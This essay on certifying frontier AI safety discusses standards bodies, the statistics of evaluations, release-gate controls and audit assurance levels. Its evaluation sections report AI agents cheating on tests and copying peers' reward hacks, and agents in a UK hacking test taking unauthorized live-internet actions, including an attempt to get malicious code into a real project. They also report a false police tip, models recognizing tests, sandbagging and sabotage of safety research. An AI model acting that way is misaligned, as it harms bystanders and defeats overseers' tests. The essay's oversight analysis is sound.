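1. It would develop tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, at first in consultation with the companies.
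2. Developers would voluntarily share models for review up to 30 days before release.
3. Once the tests proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US.
4. The body would eventually build its own secret tests, so that companies could not train their models to pass.

Hassabis wanted independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI on the board, and he wanted most of the money to come from industry. He hoped the body would be running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

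Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported support for the plan from rivals, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Elon Musk. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the framework "excellent". The Trump administration was divided. It had publicly resisted an approval agency for AI but had also stepped in twice in about five weeks to restrict or delay access to frontier models.

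By September, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a joint standards body, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work on September 15, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). But Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had advised Trump against the idea, according to Gold's *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (2026).

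The three companies had wanted federal oversight of the plan, but a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relayed The Information's report that the companies would go ahead without federal oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The reports did not explain how it would enforce any of this.

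Government may yet return to the plan. In October, Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the task force's chair, Jay Clayton, may permit industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards. The three companies do not appear to have launched their body by early December. The six companies in the White House accord are due to have minimum internal standards by January 31, so each may write its own before a common standard exists.

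The comparison with FINRA is misleading without a government agency to oversee the planned authority. American law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join FINRA, and the SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules. A firm that FINRA expels generally can no longer deal with the public, but an AI company that disliked a voluntary body's standard could resign and keep selling its models. The planned authority looks more like the private committee that wrote international accounting standards before 2001.

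Industry involvement does not by itself disqualify a standard. COSO was private too, and one of its five sponsors represented finance executives. A regulator could refuse to recognize the new body's standards for certification unless the body publishes drafts, answers comments and gives people without ties to the developers a majority on its board. The SEC pressed the international accounting body to reform in a similar way.

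### Whether a standard would last long enough

Many people who work on AI evaluation doubt that anyone should set fixed standards yet. Tests that seemed hard a year ago may no longer separate a safe model from a dangerous one. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests. An officer could keep truthfully certifying that a model passed an official test after the test had stopped measuring anything useful. If the law attached a safe harbor to that test, the company would have a financial reason to defend the test.

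Standards bodies have mostly avoided prescribing specific tests, metrics or thresholds. In its 2025 outline for a standard on testing AI, NIST did not expect to recommend specific methods because they were changing so quickly. A later NIST draft gives organizations a procedure for designing their own evaluations instead of "one-size-fits-all tests", according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). An international specification on AI quality contains no exact metrics or thresholds because they vary from system to system, according to its summary on the AI Standards Hub.

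This flexibility makes sense for engineers, but it removes most of the ways an officer's certificate could be false. If every company designs its own evaluation, two officers could certify compliance with the same standard after tests of very different difficulty.

More specific guidance is starting to appear. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by the leading developers, asked for an appendix on advanced general-purpose AI in its *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025). The appendix would draw on practices that the group's members had documented. An international network of government AI institutes, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, has also published best practices for automated evaluations (NAAIMES (2026)). These practices could plausibly contribute to a standard, but guidance on how to run a test well doesn't establish what score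 should stop a release.

A deeper objection is that making a criterion more measurable can make it less relevant, even if the technology stands still. Bodkin and colleagues describe a survey of 25 AI researchers about the danger of AI systems automating AI research. One respondent warned that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger that worries people. For example, a rule that no AI system may write more than 90% of a company's code would be easy to audit, but a company could comply while its systems made all the important research decisions.

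Neither objection rules out standards. Some parts of a certificate should change slowly, such as the duties to disclose every test within a defined scope, record failures, and name the people who made the release decision. A legislature could put those duties in the law and leave the tests to a schedule that a recognized body updates. The officer would certify against the edition of the schedule in force on the day of the release decision, and a later edition would not make an earlier certificate false.

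Hassabis suggests updating the tests perhaps every quarter and replacing any that have become too easy for models. That pace would be hard to combine with public comment. NIST gave people about two months to respond to its latest draft. A comment period that long would leave about a month each quarter to write the new tests and consider the responses. Secret tests would make public comment even harder, because people can't comment on questions they can't see. Secrecy is also a problem because assurance standards generally require that the people relying on a report can see its criteria.

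One way around this is to hold the public consultation on the rules for choosing tests. Those rules could specify which dangers the schedule must cover, how much effort testers must put into eliciting a model's abilities, and when a test has become too easy to keep. The body could then replace individual tests quickly. For each secret test, it could publish a description and let a regulator see the questions. An officer could certify that the company ran the current tests as the rules require and reported every result. The rules should bar the officer from citing a test as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability if the best models have already reached the top score on it.

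## What safety evaluations can prove about a model

A test can prove that a model has a capability but can only suggest that it lacks one. If a model breaks into a well-defended computer network during a test, it has shown that it can, regardless of later results. If it fails, better elicitation might still have brought the ability out. This is why "the model lacks capability X" is one of the hardest statements for an executive to sign.

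### What a failed attempt leaves open

Elicitation covers the instructions testers give a model, the tools they connect to it, the computing power they let it use and the number of tries they allow. Changing any of these can change the evaluation's result.

Computing power alone can make a large difference to how well a model performs. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash on simple questions at several levels of effort. The model was consistently right on 8% of the groups of questions when it had to answer without reasoning first, and on about 45% when it had a large reasoning budget. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also found that raising the usual cap on computing power for AI agents changed what they could do and how fast the most advanced models seemed to be improving.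 A government planning one important attack might well spend more on it than a tester spends on a whole evaluation.

The number of attempts matters just as much. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the security company Gray Swan, includes attempts to get past models' safeguards and obtain help with biological weapons. A single attempt on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a 2.9% chance of success, so a tester who stopped after five would probably have seen the safeguards hold every time. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 24 would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once, though getting an answer is a long way from having a weapon.

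People can also change a model after the test. Fine-tuning (training a finished model further on new data) can restore abilities that the developer tried to leave out. In October 2026 AISI reported on protein-design models whose developers had filtered dangerous biological data out of the training set. The filtering worked, but AISI found that its effect would not necessarily last after fine-tuning. This matters most for models that anyone can download or that someone steals.

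An officer can certify what the testers tried, but not that nobody could have tried harder. A reader can then judge whether a determined attacker would have tried much more.

### How many clean runs a claim needs

When a claim is about how often a model does something, such as leaking a customer's files, simple algebra shows how strongly a record with no such incidents supports the claim.

Suppose the model fails on any one run with probability p, and the runs are independent. The chance of n runs without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, take the value of p at which a clean record would be only 5% likely:

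(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the result is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures at that rate in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
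| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 10 |

After 1,000 runs without a failure, a model's true failure rate could be zero or 0.3%. At 0.3%, a product used 10 million times would fail 30,000 times. To support a claim that the rate is below one in a million, a company would need about 3 million clean runs. That is feasible for short questions that a computer can grade, but a test in which an agent works for an hour or two would cost $30 million at $10 a run.

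A single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, so after one failure in 1,000 runs, the true rate could be as high as 0.47%. If the company then repairs the model, the count of runs starts again from zero, because the earlier runs tested a version it no longer sells.

Graders can also miss failures. If an automated grader misses one in five, the upper bound on the failure rate after n tests with no recorded failures rises from 3/n to 3.75/n. AISI used an AI monitor to look for cheating in its hacking tests, and it treats its counts as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases.

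### Why real use breaks the assumptions

The rule of three assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the situations in which the model will later be used, but most AI tests meet neither condition.

*Humanity's First Exam* measures the first problem well, although its questions have nothing to do with safety. It has 544 questions in 136 groups of four closely related versions, and Kelly and colleagues had 18 models answer every question six times. The questions are easy for people, who got 91% of a sample right. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers also calculated how often a model would be right on all four tries at all four versions, or 16 correct answers in a row. By that standard, the same five models averaged 86%.

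GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with correct answers on 97.8% of single tries. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have got 16 in a row right about 70% of the time. It actually did so 92% of the time, because it nearly always failed certain questions and almost never failed the rest.

When repeated runs of a scenario tend to give the same result, a model's consistency score rises, but the rule of three becomes unreliable because it assumes that runs are independent. Suppose a company reports 1,000 clean runs, made up of 10 scenarios run 100 times each. If the model always passes or always fails a given scenario, the company has made only 10 independent observations, and at 95% confidence, up to 26% of similar scenarios could still produce a failure. Certificates should therefore give the number of different scenarios as well as the number of runs.

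The choice of scenarios can also decide the result. In one of the 136 groups, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version of the question, and 78 of the 108 answers to it were wrong. The other three versions produced 11 wrong answers in total. A tester who had written only those three would have reported that nearly every model could do the task. The benchmark's error rates also don't apply to ordinary questions, because it includes only questions that some model had already failed.

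Attackers' inputs are even less like a random sample. Attackers look for an input that works, and once they find one, they can reuse it and share it.

Agents also influence one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on about 20,000 agents to see whether they copied each other's cheating, meaning work that passed an automated check without doing the task. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Many companies now use models in teams, and a clean record from agents that worked alone is weak evidence of how the same model will behave there.

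### Testing what a model will do

Some tests look for things a model might do without being asked, such as cheating or attacking a bystander, rather than what it can do on request. AISI calls this a significantly harder scientific problem, since the test has to give the model an opportunity to misbehave and the tester has to work out whether it did.

Gray Swan's tracker measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using. Across 20 models, the share of runs with cheating ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

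A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance, so the test supports the claim that one model cheats much less than the other on tasks like these. The exact rates are less certain. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8%. By the formula above, even a model that never cheated in 25 scenarios could cheat in up to 11% of similar ones. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers, which matters when relying on its rankings.

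A test by AISI in July 2026 had more serious results. AISI's *Incident Report* reports that its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on July 28, during a routine hacking evaluation. The testers had given the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters to find out the most the models could do. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorized actions on the live internet. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* attributes 17 of the 19 unauthorized actions to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

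In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent opened an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to get malicious code into a real project. AISI knew of no actual harm. iTnews reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* that an agent in another run published its own GitHub password so that other agents taking the same test could use the account. Runs of a safety test can therefore also interfere with one another.

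These results prove that the models could and would do such things under those conditions. They don't measure how often this happens for ordinary customers, who use the models with the filters on. They also show how easily a small test can miss a problem. At a rate of 10 in 122, a tester who stopped after ten runs would have had about a 43% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

### When the model recognizes the test

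A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it would elsewhere, or it may behave worse if it infers that nobody can get hurt. It could also deliberately perform badly to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

After the July incident, AISI was unsure how far Mythos 5 had recognized that its targets were real people, according to the technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog. The model's written reasoning contained evidence for and against this. iTnews reports that the agent judged GitHub to be genuine but apparently treated the developers on it as part of the exercise.

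Anthropic explored the same question by editing the transcript of another incident to make it clearer that the setting was not a simulation. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions.

So a belief that "it's only a test" probably doesn't explain all of the bad behavior, but it may explain some of the good behavior in other tests. Suppose a new model attacks less often than its predecessor in the same test, but also remarks more often that it is being tested. The new model may be safer, better at recognizing evaluations, or both. An officer could truthfully certify that the attack rate fell in the test, but could not infer from this alone that it also fell when customers use the model.

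Hiding the test from the model is difficult. When AISI put an open-source agent inside one of its sealed test environments, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred who one of the human operators was, despite AISI's countermeasures. A model's behavior can also depend on who it thinks is testing it. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment by the research lab Transluce, which kept the task the same and varied who the model thought was asking. Models tended to be more cautious when they thought the person worked for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but AI company employees run most of the tests. Models are also becoming harder to monitor, so testers can rely less on a model's written reasoning to find out what it has noticed.

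Auditors disagree about the remedy. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behavior when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that random samples of real use don't reveal new problems before they happen. Both are probably right. A company could run tests to cover dangers that customers have not yet encountered, and sample real use to check whether the test results hold there.

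Making a test realistic can also put the public at risk. Anthropic disclosed in October that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions during tests and internal use, as Southern reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). One of the forms was a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. According to Fortune, the false tip took two months to be detected and reported, so an officer who signed a certificate in the meantime would not have known about it. Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for all its internal evaluations. That protects the public, but the tests now resemble ordinary use less closely, because customers' agents can use the web.

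### Whether the test measures what its name says

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A hacking benchmark has construct validity if models with higher scores really are better at hacking.

Cheating by models is currently one of the main threats to what safety evaluations can prove. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average. In more than a third of those passes, the model had cheated, for example by finding a published solution online or reading the file that held the answer. Excluding those passes, the average was 26.1%. Telling models not to cheat made cheating much less common overall, but eight models still cheated under the strictest wording, and four cheated more often after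 a warning.

NIST calls it "solution contamination" when an agent passes a test using information it would not have in the situation the test imitates. AISI found cheating in all of its own hacking evaluations.

A model that passes a hacking test by cheating looks like a better hacker than it is, which would lead the company to add safeguards it didn't need. But an agent that gets hold of the answer file has sometimes got past a barrier to do so, and that may be a more worrying ability than the one under test. The safety certificate should therefore report passes with and without cheating, and describe how the cheating worked.

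Tests for cheating have validity problems too. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) describes a small experiment in which OpenAI's Astra was told that the test was about its "ability to play chess". The model used a chess program in all 20 games without disclosing it. After Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" that ruled out outside help, the model used the program in none of five games. With only five games, the true rate could still be as high as 45%, but a drop from 20 out of 20 is hard to attribute to luck. The first version may have measured how the model interpreted an ambiguous phrase as much as its honesty, although a more honest player would have disclosed the program.

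Human reviewers and AI judges both make mistakes when they count how often agents cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in its tasks and automatically detects when an agent takes one. This makes the counts much more reliable, though they probably miss shortcuts that nobody planted.

### What a report of a test should contain

Readers can allow for these problems only if the developer describes the test in enough detail. In 2025 a group of researchers published STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations in system cards. It asks developers to explain:

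- how the test relates to a specific threat;
- how they built and graded it;
- which version of the model they tested, and how they elicited its abilities;
- how the model scored, and how people scored on the same questions;
- how they drew their conclusion, including what result would have changed it.

The last item, a threshold set before the test, probably adds most to a certificate, because a company that sets its threshold afterwards can always choose one that suits it. If the company writes down beforehand that a score above 60% will mean stronger safeguards, and the model scores 64%, the officer cannot easily explain the result away.

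STREAM concerns only reporting, so a developer could follow it fully and still describe a weak test. It also covers only one group of dangers. Reports on tests of agents need further details, such as whether the agents could reach the internet or each other, and how often they appeared to recognize that they were being tested. Still, an auditor could check most of STREAM's items against company records, and two auditors would usually agree on whether an item was missing.

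### What a bounded claim looks like

Evaluations can still be useful for certification, because much of the difficulty comes from claims that leave out the conditions of the test.

Government testers already qualify their safety findings. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research and found no confirmed case, but noted that the range of scenarios was limited and that the models might have recognized the test. After testing later models, AISI wrote that its results were not enough to conclude that these models would never undermine safety work in real conditions. It did report that Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage at about twice the rate of Claude Opus 4.6. Such comparisons are often more reliable than absolute rates because a flaw in the test tends to affect both models, unless one is better at recognizing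 the test.

Developers can limit their claims as well. Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risk covers only harm caused largely by the model's own actions, not deliberate misuse by people. An internal team and METR then reviewed the argument, with access to unpublished evidence. Anthropic says both accepted its estimate of the risk but doubted some of the evidence and reasoning behind it.

Even a claim that a model can't do something can be reasonable if the model falls far short. If good testers with a large budget can't get it through the easy early steps of an attack, it very likely can't complete the attack. In 2024, AISI published a template for such arguments about hacking. These arguments go out of date quickly, though, because the length of hacking task that models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months, according to AISI's more recent measurements.

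Here is an invented example of a bounded claim about how an agent behaves:

> From November 2 to 13, 2026, our staff gave version 4.1 of the model 300 different office tasks, ten times each. In every task it could have copied confidential files to an outside server. It had the tools that customers get, and our additional safeguards were off. We found no copying in 3,000 runs. Our automated reviewer caught 46 of 50 cases we had planted to check it. In 9% of runs the model mentioned that it might be in a test. We did not test the model after further training, or together with other agents.

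Company records could disprove any false sentence in it. A reader can also use it to calculate an upper bound on the share of similar tasks in which the model would copy files at least once in ten tries. If each task counts as one observation, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. Allowing for the cases that the reviewer missed raises it to about 1.1%. If the company had advertised "3,000 clean runs", a reader might have calculated 0.1% instead.

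Someone has to decide whether 1.1% is low enough. It might be for office files, if the company also monitors where they go. It would be far too high for help with an engineered epidemic, and no practical number of clean runs could show a rate that most people would accept. For such dangers, an officer would do better to attest to the safeguards around the model and to evidence that they were working at the time.

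## Turning a safety framework into controls an outsider can test

An officer who attests to safeguards needs evidence that they ran, but a typical safety framework doesn't specify what that evidence would be. It contains promises such as "we evaluate every model before release", which an auditor can't test because a company could reasonably read "evaluate", "model" and "release" in several ways. To make the promise testable, the company has to turn it into an internal control by defining the event that triggers the control, the person responsible for it, the gate that stops a release, the record it leaves and the process for exceptions.

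### From a promise to a control

Developers run many versions of their models at once, as Brundage and colleagues point out, so "release" can refer to more than one event. Some versions go to partners as previews, some to a single customer, and some stay inside the company as tools with wider permissions than the public product. The risk can also change without a new model, for example when engineers connect a new tool or relax a filter. A sensible definition of release would cover any new set of weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that people outside the training team can use. Changes to tools and filters happen far more often, so they probably need a separate, shorter check.

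A control's owner should be one named person who can stop the release and whose pay doesn't depend on the launch date. If a committee owns the control, an auditor who finds a missed evaluation may never learn who should have run it.

Software makes a stronger gate than a meeting, which people can forget to hold. The software can block any model that lacks an approval tied to its fingerprint, a short code computed from the weights that changes if anyone alters them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) suggests a corresponding test, in which auditors verify that the company deployed the same version it evaluated.

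The record has to be made when the control runs, because staff who reconstruct it after an incident already know what they would like it to show. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) makes this complaint about the FRONTIER Act, the House bill on AI audits, arguing that oversight begins too late without truly independent checks and records made at the time.

The controls need an official process for exceptions because emergencies happen. If a security flaw needs fixing tonight and the required tests take a week, staff without such a process will bypass the tests and leave no record of it.

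Put together, the control might read like this invented example:

> Before anyone outside the training team can use a new set of weights, the head of evaluations confirms that staff have completed every test on the current schedule and that the required safeguard is in place for every score above its threshold. The deployment system blocks any weights without this confirmation. It keeps the test results, the weights' fingerprint, the time and the approver's name for seven years. Only the chief executive can approve an exception, in writing and for no more than 14 days. The board's safety committee receives each exception within two days.

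An outsider could catch the company breaking any sentence of that. The original promise had only six words and was much safer to sign.

### Testing the design and the operation

Auditors test a control in two ways. In a test of design, they work out whether the control would stop the failure it is meant to prevent if everyone followed it. In a test of operation, they check whether people actually followed it.

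To test the design, an auditor might follow one release from the first request to the launch, then ask an engineer to push an unapproved dummy model through a copy of the deployment system. The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the American standard for auditing financial controls, has auditors ask "what could go wrong?" and pay particular attention to managers overriding controls. At an AI company, the auditor would want to know who can switch the gate off and whether doing so leaves a record. What the gate checks also matters, because a gate that only checks whether a test report exists will accept a blank one.

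To test whether a control operates in practice, the auditor should start from the models in use, taken from server logs or billing records, and look for the evaluation that belongs to each. An auditor who starts from the company's evaluation reports will see only models that have an evaluation and will miss any that don't. Similarly, Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run on contractors' platforms for eleven months, and an auditor who sampled only customers' conversations would have missed the gap however large the sample was.

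Gomez and colleagues list other ways to test whether a framework operates. An auditor can check the board's minutes for releases that went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns, or look for a documented case in which the framework stopped or changed a decision. The auditor should suspect that a gate that has stopped nothing in three years is a formality, though the models may all have been fine. The paper cites Equifax, the credit-reporting company that hackers breached in 2017, as a warning from another industry. Equifax had risk registers and incident policies, but it had left known flaws unpatched.

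### How many instances to check

Some controls, such as approvals for staff to access model weights, run thousands of times a year. Auditors can't check every instance by hand, so they take a sample. According to the *Financial Audit Manual* (2001) from GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, the sample size generally depends on how effective the auditor expects the control to be and how many failures they expect to find.

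Suppose an auditor picks 25 approvals at random and finds all 25 in order. The formula for clean test runs also gives the highest plausible failure rate, p, for a control. At 90% confidence:

(1 − p)^25 = 0.10

p = 1 − 0.10^(1/25) ≈ 0.088

The auditor therefore has 90% confidence that the failure rate is below about 9%. If the company granted 10,000 approvals that year, as many as 880 could have been faulty. One failure among the 25 would raise the bound to about 15%. To lower it to 1%, the auditor would have to test 230 approvals and find no failures.

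Whether 9% is good enough depends on what other safeguards are in place. It may be acceptable for approving travel expenses, but it is a poor result for access to model weights, because a thief could take the whole model with one faulty approval.

Release gates run much less often. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major model releases come roughly every 110 days, so a developer with 12 releases a year is probably counting smaller versions too. If one of the 12 skipped the gate, an auditor who checked three at random would have a 75% chance of missing it, and one who checked six would have a 50% chance. GAO's manual tells auditors to consult a statistician when they want to sample from a small population. With 12 releases, it is simpler to check all of them, which takes a little more time but removes the sampling error.

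A clean result for all 12 releases covers only that year. If each release were an independent trial, 12 passes would still be compatible with a future failure rate of about 17%. The officer should therefore use the past tense and certify that the company *evaluated* every model that year.

### Grading one missed gate

If the auditor finds that only 11 of the 12 releases went through the gate, the officer can no longer sign the statement about every model, but could sign for the 11 and describe the twelfth.

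The auditor still has to decide how serious the failure is, and the proportion, one in 12, is not much help. As in finance, the grade should depend on what the weakness could have let through. Two versions of the missed gate would deserve different grades:

- The model was a smaller version of one that had already passed. An engineer mislabeled it, a daily check of deployed models caught the mistake the next morning, and the late tests found nothing. This is a deficiency, and the company should fix the labeling.
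- The model was the company's most capable yet. A vice president had the gate switched off to meet a launch date, and nobody noticed until the audit. This is the equivalent of a material weakness, even if the late tests also found nothing, because the same person could have released a dangerous model in the same way.

An AI certificate could copy the accounting rule that a company with even one material weakness cannot report its controls as effective, but someone would first have to define "material" for AI. One workable definition is any failure that could have let a developer release a model without testing it for a catastrophic capability, when no other control was likely to catch the missing test in time.

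### Sub-certification

A chief executive can't inspect 12 sets of test records, let alone 10,000 access approvals. Large companies handle the same problem in their accounts with sub-certification. Managers sign statements about the parts of the business they run, their superiors rely on those to sign broader ones, and the chief executive signs last.

At an AI developer, the head of evaluations might sign a statement that the scheduled tests were complete, the head of security one that only approved staff had access to the weights, and the head of deployment one that the gate was active on every platform. These statements give the executive a basis for signing. They also come from the people most likely to know whether they are true, who could lose their jobs for signing a false one.

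There is some evidence that this changes behavior. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments in which people who felt accountable for a decision checked more and deferred less to automation. Brundage and colleagues cite research in which financial audits improved when lead auditors had to sign their findings.

Sub-certification can also leave nobody with much responsibility. Each manager signs for one part, "to my knowledge", and the executive signs relying on all of them. If the certificate proves false, the executive can blame the managers, and they can blame each other. This is most likely to happen with systems that fall between departments. For example, a head of deployment might honestly sign for every customer product while a contractors' platform, run by another team, is on nobody's list.

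Honest mistakes also add up. If 20 managers each sign a statement, and each has an independent 2% chance of being unknowingly wrong, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one statement is false.

A few rules would limit the damage. Each sub-certificate should name the controls it covers, the evidence the manager looked at and any exceptions. Somebody should certify that the list of controls is complete. Managers need to be able to refuse to sign without being punished, and the law should make clear that collecting signatures does not relieve executives of their own duty to ask questions.

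Managers at the bottom of the chain at AI developers may also not understand the work they are signing for. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 its Claude models led 26% of its research and development work, completing most of a task while a person supervised and approved the result. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". If an AI system wrote the software that runs the safety tests, a manager could certify that the tests were complete without knowing whether they worked.

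The paper proposes "comprehension audits" in response. An independent auditor picks a piece of work, and the people responsible must explain it without help from AI. If they can't, they stop developing it until they can. Developers would surely object to the delay, and the paper reports no trial of the idea at a frontier company. But a spot check on sub-certifiers would take little effort, since ten minutes of questions would probably show whether the head of evaluations understood what they had signed.

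### Assurance levels and the access they need

How much an outside auditor can confirm depends on what the company lets them see. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs are the paper's rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor can see | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system, with filters on and off; written statements from the company; a few key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems |
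| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals; samples of training and test logs; records of decisions and incidents; staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
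| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections, with several independent teams | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. For certification, the difference between those levels matters most. Auditors at AAL-1 largely take the company's word for how it works, so they could not confirm that staff followed a release gate. Auditors at AAL-2 could confirm this, and in the paper's example of an AAL-2 conclusion, the auditor repeated the company's capability tests and confirmed that the release gate "was followed for this deployment".

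A law requiring executives to certify compliance with a framework would therefore need assurance close to AAL-2. The cost is not a serious obstacle for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Protecting their secrets is harder, since an auditor with deep access could leak them or have them stolen. The paper suggests monitored laptops, work on company premises, and splitting sensitive material among members of the audit team. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do.

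The paper also recommends that audit findings lapse when the facts they rest on change. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, check releases and incidents as they happen, and monitor settings automatically. A yearly certificate works well for governance but is poorly suited to settings that need constant monitoring.

### Auditors on the inside

Internal auditors could do much of this work. They are employees or contractors who check a company's controls and report to its board, so that the managers they examine can't easily silence them. Banks and listed companies have had internal auditors for decades.

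Gomez and colleagues divide audits into three layers. Audits of the models themselves show danger most directly, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest. Audits of the surrounding systems, such as access controls and monitoring, last longer and can draw on ordinary cybersecurity skills. Governance audits, which cover questions such as who may approve a release, are the cheapest and most durable, but a company can pass one because its procedure is sound even while the underlying technology fails. The paper's sample plan gives 100 working days to the company's cyberattack evaluations and 80 to its incident response.

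Internal auditors' conclusions also depend on their access. They can judge a control's design from policies and procedures alone, but to judge its operation they need interviews, incident records and, for technical controls, the logs. The paper favors a permanent chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists, because the most sensitive material can then stay with employees. A developer could start with less in-house capacity. Monzo, a British bank, went from fully outsourced internal audit in 2018 to a largely in-house team by 2024.

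Internal audit gives the signing officer an early warning, but outsiders have less reason to trust it. Brundage and colleagues consider it not independent enough to provide credible assurance on its own. For financial controls, the PCAOB lets an outside auditor use the work of internal auditors who are competent and objective, but the outside auditor must do more of the testing itself as the risk rises.

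### What developers do now

Developers currently do very little to turn their safety frameworks into controls an outsider can test, at least in public. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, did not yet exist. They wrote that outside assessments covered a single point in time, focused on models, and rarely examined the company's organization. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that any assurance covered compliance with safety frameworks.

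The best examples are narrow. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. METR worked from written answers, interviews and a checklist of assumptions, and mostly did not inspect the underlying sensitive evidence. It also reviewed OpenAI's tests of whether people could retrain one of its open models to be dangerous, using descriptions of the method without testing the model. That is closer to a test of design than of operation. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, got deeper access when OpenAI let it read two models' hidden reasoning for a limited time.

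The White House accord may change this once the companies that signed it hire auditors. Nothing yet shows that these auditors will test a year of release decisions, or that the companies will give them the access to do so.

### Who may audit

The accord does not specify who counts as an auditor. Desai, whose firm Schellman sells AI assurance, warns that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigor. She gives the example of a firm that helps design a company's controls and then reports favorably on them. Her remedies include minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of auditors' work.

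Auditors have a conflict of interest when the companies they audit pay them, as Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen showed. AEF-1, the checklist for outside evaluations, says payment should not depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues think that is too weak, because an auditor who wants next year's contract or continued access still has a reason to be lenient. They wanted progress by the end of 2026 toward arrangements in which the audited company does not pay the auditor directly. Instead, the six companies in the accord are due to hire their own auditors by that date.

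Other professions limit how much an auditor may earn from one client, typically to 10% or 15% of the auditor's total fees. There may be too few frontier developers for such a limit to work. A firm that audited only those six companies, for equal fees, would earn about 17% of its fees from each. It would need other clients, or regulators would need to set a looser limit.

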